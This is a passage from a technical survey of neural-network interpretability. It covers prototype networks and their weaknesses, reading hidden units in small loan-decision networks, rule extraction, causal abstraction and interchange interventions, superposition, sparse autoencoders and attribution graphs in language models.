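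Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed the same problem in ProtoPNet. They changed the pixels of bird photographs by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head could then match the bird's stomach better than its head, although the network still named the right species. They tried to move the match for each of the five most active prototypes in 200 photographs. They succeeded for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and in 93.0% with another.

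Their other experiment involved a fault that could arise without deliberate tampering. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The compression was barely visible, but the networks learned to use it. When test photographs of those species were compressed the same way, accuracy was 80–82%, depending on the encoder. Without the compression, it fell to 45–50%, and the similarity scores of the top prototypes dropped too. Someone reading the explanations would have seen matching bird parts but no sign that compression mattered.

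Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the success rate of the tampering to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Randomly compressing half the training photographs of every species made the similarity scores much steadier and nearly closed the accuracy gap. This precaution takes little effort, but the developer has to suspect the fault first.

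Davoodi and colleagues asked people to judge how well prototypes matched patches of unaltered photographs. They recruited workers online, tested them before the study and excluded those who failed check questions. The workers saw two pairs at a time, each made up of a prototype and its matched patch, and said whether one, both or neither pair showed similar things. Across 1,984 comparisons, they accepted 40% of ProtoPNet's matches. TesNet had the highest acceptance rate of the six prototype designs, at only 43%, although the workers had found 95% of its prototypes meaningful when judging each prototype by itself.

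This is probably because training requires the network to tell classes apart, which it can do without finding close matches. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a photograph only has to be closer to the right class's prototypes than to those of other classes. On a set of seven kinds of cats and dogs, TesNet was about 88% accurate with one prototype per kind, even though the patches it matched looked very unlike those prototypes.

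In another part of the study, workers saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph and guessed the network's answer. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool. Each prototype was labelled with its class number, so workers could have done well by counting how often each number appeared, even if the pictures did not look alike to them. The researchers had also left out photographs for which ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's answer. The 96% is good evidence that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but little evidence of whether they understand the matches.

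### Attempts to make the matches clearer

A match with a prototype doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture was responsible. Poché and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity with red, round objects. An early response, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), adds an explanation of each prototype after training. This makes the match easier to interpret, but it relies on a post-hoc explanation, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

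Later designs change the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe one that shows several patches for each prototype, so that people can look for what the patches have in common. PIP-Net trains each prototype to respond to the same part of an object in different pictures, but users still have to work out what the part is. LucidPPN separates colour from other features but, according to *OPAL* (2026), relies on another model to find the parts. If each prototype has a clear meaning, people can also inspect the prototypes and remove those that show only background.

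Elhadri and colleagues consider it an unresolved problem that the networks judge similarity differently from people. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect this difference: prototypes learned without labelled concepts may capture patterns that recur in the pictures but mean nothing to people.

The newest designs have not yet had the most relevant test, which is whether people think the prototypes resemble the input. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes resemble the input more closely than those of the best earlier method on five data sets, by 17% on average. It measured resemblance with two formulas designed to approximate human judgement, because asking people was not feasible. Repeating Davoodi and colleagues' comparison using these prototypes would show whether people accept more than 43% of the matches.

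## Reading the hidden units of a shallow network

ProtoPNet's prototypes account for its final sum, but its encoder has too many layers for anyone to follow by hand. In a shallow network, an analyst who has the weights can sometimes account for every step from the inputs to the decision. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Run a set of inputs through the trained network and record each hidden unit's activation.
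2. Tabulate the activations against the inputs and outputs.
3. Inspect the weights into each unit, which show which inputs raise or lower its activation, and the weights out of it, which show how it affects each output.
4. Group the inputs that produce similar patterns of activation.
5. Name each unit after a property that the inputs with high activations share and the others lack.
6. Write the output as a function of the named units and compare it with the network's actual answers.

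For the loan network, the table of eight applicants already covers the first two steps. Grouping the applicants by their activations leaves four patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 000, 010, 100 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 001, 011, 101 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 110 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 111 | approve |

Unit h1 is on only for 110 and 111, the two applicants with both a steady income and low debt. The incoming weights confirm this. Income and low debt each add 1 to the sum and the constant subtracts 1, so either one alone brings the sum only to zero. Unit h2 is on for the four applicants with a guarantor. The bank approves if the two activations add up to more than 0.5, so one active unit is enough. The output is therefore "h1 or h2", which means

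approve if (steady income and low debt) or guarantor

An analyst can get the same rule from the outputs alone, but can also use the units to answer the developer's question about applicants 101 and 110, who have equal scores. Unit h2 produced the approval of 101, and h1 that of 110.

### The same decisions from a different network

Suppose another bank uses a network with a single hidden unit:

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1)

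It approves the loan if h is above 0.5.

| h | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 010, 100 | refuse |
| 1 | 001, 110 | approve |
| 2 | 011, 101 | approve |
| 3 | 111 | approve |

This network makes the same decision as the first for all eight applicants, but it has no unit for "steady income and low debt". Its one unit works like a points system in which an applicant needs two points. A guarantor is worth two, and steady income and low debt are worth one each. Applicants 001 and 110 produce the same activation, so the output can't depend on whether the points came from a guarantor or from steady income and low debt.

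Logical explanations hold for both networks because they depend only on the decision each input gets. For example, {guarantor} is an abductive explanation of 111's approval in both. The reading with two named units is true only of the first network. Someone who inferred the rule from the second network's decisions and then said that the network checks separately for "income and low debt" would be wrong, and no query about these eight applicants would reveal the mistake.

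The difference would matter if the bank started accepting partial guarantees. Suppose an applicant has no steady income, debt that is not low, and a guarantee recorded as 0.6. The first network's score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it approves. In the second network, h is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so that network refuses. A reader could predict this disagreement from the weights but not from the table of eight decisions.

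### What researchers found in early networks

In the late 1980s, several groups trained small networks and tried to work out what the hidden units had learned. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained a network with 24 hidden units on artificial sound patterns made up of six frequency bands at nine points in time. The network had to detect through heavy noise whether a tone rose at the beginning or stayed level, and it was right 97.8% of the time.

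Plaut and Hinton drew each unit's 54 incoming weights as a picture with the same layout as the input, so a reader could see which part of the sound affected the unit. They also shrank every weight slightly at each training update, so weights that didn't help with the task faded towards zero, and the size of the rest indicated how much they mattered. The large weights were mainly on the part of the pattern where a rising tone differs from a level one.

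In 1988, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to distinguish real sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a similarly shaped rock. Each echo consisted of 60 numbers, and they split 208 echoes into training and test sets of 104, each with a similar mix of angles. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a description of the data that Scott Fahlman maintained, gives their results. Networks without hidden units classified 73.1% of the test echoes correctly, compared with 87.6% for three hidden units, 90.4% for twelve and 89.2% for 24. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 82.7%. Three hidden units may be a better choice than twelve for anyone who intends to read them, since the extra nine add less than three percentage points.

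Gorman and Sejnowski used the patterns of incoming weights to relate the hidden units to features of the echo, such as its bandwidth and how it began and died away.

The best-known network of the period was NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained to convert English spelling into speech sounds. It pronounced one letter at a time, using the letters on either side as context. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, thought the network was too large to understand by looking at individual weights, so he clustered its activation patterns. For each of 48 sounds, he averaged the activations of the 80 hidden units whenever the network produced that sound correctly, then grouped the sounds with the most similar averages.

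The main division was between vowels and consonants, with two exceptions. The vowels split first by whether they are made at the front or back of the mouth, then by tongue height. The consonants mostly grouped by spelling, so the sounds usually written with a "t" were together. Rosenberg later found that much of the vowel structure was already present in how English spells its vowels, which could explain why these groups formed even though nothing in the training data described tongues or mouths. Clusters of activations can therefore reflect a pattern that was already in the data.

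*What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a more detailed reading of a network with ten hidden units. Berkeley and his colleagues had trained the network on 576 short logical arguments to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted its activations for all 576 arguments. The points often fell into separate bands, and they then looked for input features that all the arguments in a band shared.

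One unit had three bands of 192 arguments each:

| Average activation | What the arguments share |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | The first premise uses "or" |
| 0.11 | The first premise uses "if … then" |
| 0.82 | The first premise uses "not both … and" |

This unit was easy to name because it identified the logical connective. An analyst who classed units only as on or off would have missed the difference between "or" and "if … then", since the unit's activations for both are close to zero. Most of the other units were harder to name. In one, 456 of the 576 arguments fell in a band near zero but had no feature in common, and the remaining bands corresponded to complicated combinations of features.

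Interpreting the bands also revealed a gap in what the network had learned. All valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands. The features behind those bands nearly matched the textbook rule, but they left out the requirement that B be negated in both the premise and the conclusion or in neither. The network could classify the training arguments correctly without checking this. It might therefore accept an invalid argument of a kind missing from the training set, and its accuracy on that set would not reveal the problem.

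Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, asked how much each unit mattered. They point out that large outgoing weights are not a reliable sign, because their effects may cancel out or the unit's activation may hardly vary. They defined a unit's relevance as

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

and used a faster approximation in practice. In one test, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. The network learned one hidden unit for the "A and B" rule, with an average relevance of 1.49, and one for the exception, with 0.17. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that follows one simple rule and is right for 15 of the 16 possible inputs.

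A hidden unit's relevance depends on which inputs the analyst counts. In the first loan network, removing h2 changes the decisions for 001, 011 and 101, while removing h1 changes only the decision for 110. If every input counts equally, h2 matters more. But in the earlier example about fidelity, few applicants have a guarantor and most have a steady income and low debt. About 50% are of type 110 and only about 4% belong to the other three types, so h1 matters far more for that bank.

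### Extracting rules from weights and activations

TREPAN learns its rules from a network's answers without looking inside. Other methods work from the weights. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, look for rules of the form "at least N of these M conditions are true". They illustrate their algorithm with a unit that has seven yes/no inputs, A to G, and turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 10.9:

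1. Group the incoming connections with similar weights. Here, three weights are close to 6 (those of A, C and F) and four are close to 1.
2. Replace each weight with the average for its group, which gives 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove any group that never affects whether the unit is on. Two of the heavy inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough without help. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, which is too little. The light inputs therefore never matter.
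4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to correct for the changes so far.
5. Write a rule for each unit. This one is on if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule where possible. Here it becomes "at least 2 of A, C and F".

In the first loan network, the algorithm would give "2 of {income, low debt}" for h1, "1 of {guarantor}" for h2 and "1 of {h1, h2}" for the output. In the second network, the rule for approval is

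(number of income and low debt that are true) + 2 × (guarantor) > 1.5

Towell and Shavlik leave a rule in this weighted form when several combinations of conditions satisfy it. Working out the combinations by hand gives the same rule as before, "income and low debt, or guarantor". This rule describes the second network's decisions correctly, but no unit corresponds to the condition "income and low debt", which the analyst introduced when rewriting the weighted rule.

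The algorithm assumes that every hidden unit is almost fully on or fully off, which was not true of Berkeley's connective unit. It also assumes that training has not changed what the units stand for. The second assumption was reasonable for Towell and Shavlik because they built their networks from biologists' rules, so most units had a name before training. They write that the method does not work for networks that start with an arbitrary structure.

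One of Towell and Shavlik's networks learned to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts. The biologists' original rules were right for 50% of the examples. After training, the network had about 3,000 connections, but the rules extracted from it fitted into one table. On new examples, these rules made no more errors than the network. The researchers suggest that the extraction removed some overfitting. This helps someone who wants the best rules, but a rule that corrects one of the network's mistakes no longer describes what the network does.

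NeuroRule, which Hongjun Lu, Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu published in 1995, relies more on activations. It removes unnecessary connections and groups each hidden unit's activations into a few typical values. It then finds rules that link the inputs to these values and rules that link the values to the outputs, and combines the two sets. In the second loan network, an activation of 0 leads to refusal, and an activation of 1, 2 or 3 leads to approval. The activation is 0 when the applicant has no guarantor and lacks a steady income, low debt or both. This approach could also handle the connective unit, because it allows for more than two values.

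### Measuring what a unit is evidence for

The older methods try to give each unit one name, which is awkward when its activation goes with several properties. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead calculate how strongly a unit's activation supports any statement about the input. They list the unit's activations over a set of inputs and call this list its reasons vector. They then multiply the probability of each input by e raised to the unit's activation, so that inputs with high activations count for more. The strength of the unit's support for a statement is

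½ × log(odds of the statement after reweighting / odds before)

For the first loan network, suppose all eight applicants are equally likely. "Income and low debt" is true of two applicants and false of six, so its odds are 2/6. Unit h1 has an activation of 1 for exactly those two, which changes the odds to 2e/6. The ratio is e, its logarithm is 1, and the strength is 0.5. The same calculation gives these results for the units of both networks:

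| Statement | h1 | h2 | h (second network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and low debt | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| The bank approves | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1.04 |

The zeros show that h1 and h2 support different statements, while the second network's unit supports all three. However, the strengths depend on the scale of the activations. If h2 were twice as large and its outgoing weight half as large, every decision would stay the same, but its support for "guarantor" would double to 1. A higher number in the last column therefore doesn't by itself mean that the unit matters more to the decision. Judging that also requires the outgoing weights, which the formula leaves out.

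Hornischer and Leitgeb tried the method on LeNet, a small image network deeper than the ones discussed here, using 1,024 handwritten digits. Units in later layers gave much more support to statements such as "the image shows a 3" than units in early layers, which gave little. To check the readings, they changed the activations of chosen units, and the network's outputs changed largely as expected.

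In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) reduce each activation to on or off. An input's neural code is the resulting string of ones and zeros, and a class's allowed codes are those that its training examples produce. They trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. To see what a unit responds to, they compared the average of the training images that turned it on with the average of those that left it off. They then examined the weights from the hidden units to the ten outputs.

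No single unit decided any digit. Unit 6 counted in favour of both 0 and 1, while unit 8 counted in favour of 0 and against 3. The average image for such a unit can be hard to interpret because it may blend several digits into a shape that none of them has.

Yerrapati and colleagues state a theorem that the network assigns an input to a class exactly when the input's code is one of that class's allowed codes. But the proof assumes that no two classes share a code. This assumption would fail in the second loan network if the bank raised its approval threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. The network would then refuse 001 and 110, with activations of 1, and approve 011, 101 and 111, with activations of 2 or 3. The hidden unit is on for all five, so refusals and approvals would share a code. An analyst should check for shared codes before treating a code as an explanation. Codes missing from the training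 examples are another difficulty, because 80 hidden units have 2⁸⁰ possible codes. Yerrapati and colleagues prove that a class's set of allowed codes eventually stops growing as examples accumulate, but they do not show how many examples this takes.

### When one hidden layer is still hard to read

A shallow network is easier to read than a deeper one partly because each hidden unit connects directly to inputs and outputs that already have names, such as income and the final decision. In a deeper network, many weights connect one hidden unit to another, so the name given to a later unit depends on how someone interpreted the earlier ones. If the network has only a few yes/no inputs, the analyst can also check every combination of them.

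A wide hidden layer removes much of this advantage. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria trained a network similar to NETtalk, with 300 hidden units, on 2,998 one-syllable words. The network learned to pronounce all of them correctly, but clustering its activations grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". The clusters followed the usual spelling rule and did not show that the network had also learned the exceptions.

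Clustering can mislead in this way because it treats every hidden unit as equally important, whereas the output depends on the outgoing weights. This happens even in the first loan network. The bank approved applicants 110 and 001, whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and refused the applicants at (0, 0). Applicant 110 is at distance 1 from the refused applicants but 1.41 from applicant 001. Multiplying the activations by the outgoing weights and adding them up gives 1 for both approved applicants and 0 for the refused ones. Bullinaria likewise found that projecting the activations through the output weights gave a clearer picture.

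With enough units, an analyst can also find patterns that mean nothing. Bullinaria looked for the combination of activations that best separated words with a long "i" from words with a short one. With 160 examples, the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when he assigned the examples to two groups at random. With all 511 examples from the training data, the separation was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even then, the combination misclassified new words that the network handled correctly. Anyone who finds a pattern in a wide layer should repeat the search with random labels and test the pattern on new inputs.

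Correlated inputs make hidden units easy to misread in networks of any width. Suppose the bank has records only for applicants 000, 100, 110 and 001. Among these four, h1 is on exactly when debt is low, so an analyst might name it "low debt". The analyst could catch the mistake by checking h1's incoming weights, which are the same for income and debt.

The weights in a trained network may reflect how strongly each input correlates with the output, even when the network doesn't need that input. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network whose correct output always equalled input A, so it needed only A. Input B had a correlation of 0.6 with the output, C had 0.2 and D had none. The average weights into the hidden unit were 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C and −0.01 for D. Removing inputs one at a time showed that A was highly relevant and the other three hardly mattered.

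A single function may also be spread across several hidden units. In Plaut and Hinton's sound network, each unit responded to several combinations of pitch and timing, and several units responded to each combination. Plaut and Hinton compare the units to an ecology in which each fills a gap left by the others, so the best weights for one unit depend on those of all the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also describe what NETtalk learned about pronunciation as distributed across many units. In such a network, an accurate label for one unit may explain very little, and it can be more useful to interpret a group of units together, as Rosenberg did with the pattern across all 80.

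## Testing a reading of the hidden units, in small and large networks

A hidden unit can track a concept perfectly without affecting any decision. Suppose the bank added a third hidden unit to the first loan network, h3 = ReLU(x1), and gave it an outgoing weight of 0. Its activation would be 1 for every applicant with a steady income and 0 for everyone else. An analyst would correctly label the unit "steady income", but the network's decisions would be unchanged. The same problem arises with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes probing as a correlational method for this reason. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

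### Switching a unit off, or replacing its activation

An analyst can intervene on a hidden unit, just as on an input, by setting its activation and running the rest of the network normally. The simplest intervention is to switch the unit off by setting it to 0. For applicant 110, setting h1 to 0 lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5, so the approval becomes a refusal. Setting h3 to 0 changes nothing.

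The analyst can also copy the activation from another applicant. Replacing 110's h1 activation with 010's again gives a score of −0.5 and a refusal, but it also shows that "low debt" is the wrong name for h1. Applicant 010 has low debt, so if the name were right, 110 would have kept her approval. Switching h1 off could not have shown this, because "low debt" and "income and low debt" both predict a refusal when the unit is off.

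Either experiment can miss a unit that matters. Switching off h1 for applicant 111 leaves a score of 0.5, and she is still approved because she has a guarantor. In large networks, later layers can similarly make up for a disabled one, so the analyst should try several inputs before concluding that a unit does nothing.

A unit can also carry no information about the case and still change the decision when switched off. Suppose a hidden unit always outputs 1, and the bank lowers the constant in the score from −0.5 to −1.5 to compensate. Switching this unit off would turn every approval except 111's into a refusal, but replacing its activation with another applicant's would change nothing.

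Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a group in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right option by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Someone who saw only the comparison with random neurons might have concluded that the group stored the answer.

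### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns single swaps into a systematic test. The analyst writes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and states which hidden units store each one. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing its variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding changes to the units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not establish where the network stores each variable. A *constructive* causal abstraction does, because it assigns each variable a separate group of units.

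For the first loan network, the algorithm could be "check whether the applicant has both income and low debt, check whether she has a guarantor, and approve if either is true". The first variable corresponds to h1 and the second to h2.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, measures how well a reading passes the test. The analyst picks a base input b and a source input s, copies the unit's activation from the source's run into the base's run, and does the same with the algorithm's variable. IIA is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree:

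N(b, with h taken from s) = A(b, with V taken from s)

Here N is the network, A the algorithm, h the unit and V the variable. Eight applicants give 64 pairs, counting those that pair an applicant with herself.

| Network | What the unit supposedly stores | Rest of the algorithm | Pairs that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, unit h1 | Income and low debt | Approve if this or a guarantor | 64 | 100% |
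| First, unit h1 | Low debt | Approve if this and income, or a guarantor | 56 | 87.5% |
| Second, unit h | Income and low debt | Approve if this or a guarantor | 40 | 62.5% |

Without interventions, all three algorithms make the right decision for every applicant. The two loan networks also make identical decisions, but swapping activations between applicants can reveal a difference. If the second network's activation for applicant 000 is replaced with its activation for 001, h becomes 1 and the network approves 000. The algorithm refuses her because 001 does not have both income and low debt, and 000 has no guarantor.

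The second row shows that a wrong name can still get a high score, here 87.5%. In all eight failures, the source has low debt, the base has no guarantor, and the two applicants differ in income. An analyst who examined these failures would soon suspect that h1 depends on income too.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

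They first looked for circuits by running each candidate part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit's units as logic gates such as "and" and "or". They accepted a reading as consistent if the value calculated from the preceding gates always matched the value read off the unit's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

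Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that could store its variables. XOR can be written as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these versions have different intermediate steps. The team tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms had such mappings, so the test could not show which one the network used.

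As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four gates. This fits the idea that the extra explanations come from spare capacity. The first loan network has no spare capacity. Removing any connection changes at least one decision, so its only perfect circuit is the whole network.

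Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in their experiments. It would also be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. The reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know what will happen if she disables a unit. It does not help someone who claims that the network first checks whether either input is true, because that claim specifies one sequence of steps, and other sequences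 passed the same tests.

### When the map supplies the algorithm

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so swapping single units can miss it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which first rotates a layer's activations, replacing them with weighted mixtures of one another. It then swaps some of the mixtures between two inputs and rotates back. A training procedure looks for the rotation that makes the network agree best with the algorithm, without changing the network itself.

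A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important is that no two inputs have the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and produce new activations that make the network give that answer. The result doesn't apply to the loan network, because 000, 010 and 100 have the same activations and no map could tell them apart.

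Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to decide whether two comparisons, "a equals b" and "c equals d", had the same result. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family reached near-perfect IIA, although they could not do the task. An untrained model has no method for the map to find, so the method must have come from the map itself.

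Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom. In the largest Pythia model tested, IIA under linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as a measure of the model's own method should. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there are known exceptions. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Analysts can also test the map on new material, since the non-linear map did badly on sentences with names absent from its training data. They can also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, as researchers did with similarity metrics, and distrust any method that still succeeds.

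### Two proposals from 2026

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. If two models share an algorithm, one model's activations should resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. The method gives a score of up to 1 when the two kinds of resemblance are indistinguishable.

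They tested it on 600 models that decided whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some models sorted the list and others counted duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Juana, two families of language models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within each family and 0.13 between them. This is in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits. A match could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant, and for the language models this came from published circuits.

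Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with statistical errors in scores such as IIA. If an analyst fixes the number of random swaps in advance, she needs at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

to estimate the score within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. For an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738 swaps. The guarantee fails if she keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often she checks, and in his experiments the best version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

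The method also requires analysts to state which swaps a score covers. Asiaee compressed a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. All 159 perfect mappings for XOR would pass, and Asiaee acknowledges that a precise estimate doesn't show whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

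### Concepts that share units

In large networks, analysts also struggle to decide what to intervene on, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across many units) rather than its own unit.

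Two activations can hold three concepts if the concepts have these directions:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the right concept. When the first two concepts are present together, each comes out at only 0.5, and when all three are present, all three outputs are 0. The arrangement therefore works only if concepts seldom occur together. It also makes single units poor targets for intervention, since setting the first activation to 0 would erase the first concept and weaken the other two.

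Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough units for all their concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a second network that turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

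z = σ(W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂z

where σ is a fixed function such as ReLU. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. A good autoencoder trained on the example above would find three features in two activations. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way, and many are easier to name than single neurons. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

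In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate. A general feature can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short" because a feature for that particular word has taken its place. Retraining with different random choices often reproduces fewer than half of the features, so an explanation that rests on a single feature may depend on those choices. Barez and colleagues recommend treating features as one possible decomposition and testing each by intervention. Suppressing a feature should remove its concept from the model's behaviour, activating it should produce the concept, and neither should have unrelated effects.

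### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one answer. To build one, researchers train transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. The transcoders replace the language model's MLP blocks, the parts made up of ordinary hidden units. This produces a surrogate model whose hidden units are features that people can try to name.

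For a given prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention weights fixed and add corrections so that the surrogate's activations match the original's. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, and the strongest influences appear as arrows in the graph.

Such a graph can suggest a chain of intermediate steps that a list of input scores would not reveal. But it covers one prompt and usually one word of output. Because attention is fixed, the graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The corrections stand for computation that the features missed. Full graphs are often too large to read without pruning or grouping the features. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and say that circuits are rarely small, necessary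 and sufficient all at once.

### How many neurons does an answer need?

Yavuz examines a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which the language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that required first identifying Simba. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 neurons related to the film. Removing the group changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. The experiment shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

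Yavuz gave similar two-step questions to three smaller models. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then began their answers with the name that answered this first step in 26 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never made a model prefer that name.

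He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, changing four neurons was enough to make one model prefer the intermediate name; it took seven in another and eight in the third. Changing the full group had this effect in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough on their own. Similarly, two separate sets of facts are each sufficient for Applicant 111's approval.

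Inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption. Yavuz therefore does not conclude that the neurons represent only the intermediate name. The effects also appeared with rephrased versions of a question but were much weaker for other questions.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can look different but offer the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. After seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model had to produce "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, which might suggest that the models used two methods.

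However, connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. A core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance in every model but the smallest, and the researchers could swap internal activations between common and rare words without spoiling the answer. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

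*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. Given this disagreement, researchers can't tell whether two circuits are interchangeable by comparing diagrams, and have to run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect several circuits for the same behaviour. It proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce that behaviour, because many combinations of connections add up to nearly the same result.

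What a circuit can explain also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, were much the same across examples of a task but also across different tasks, so they reveal little about what is special to any one task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples, which makes them little help in explaining the task in general.

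### Checking descriptions written by machines

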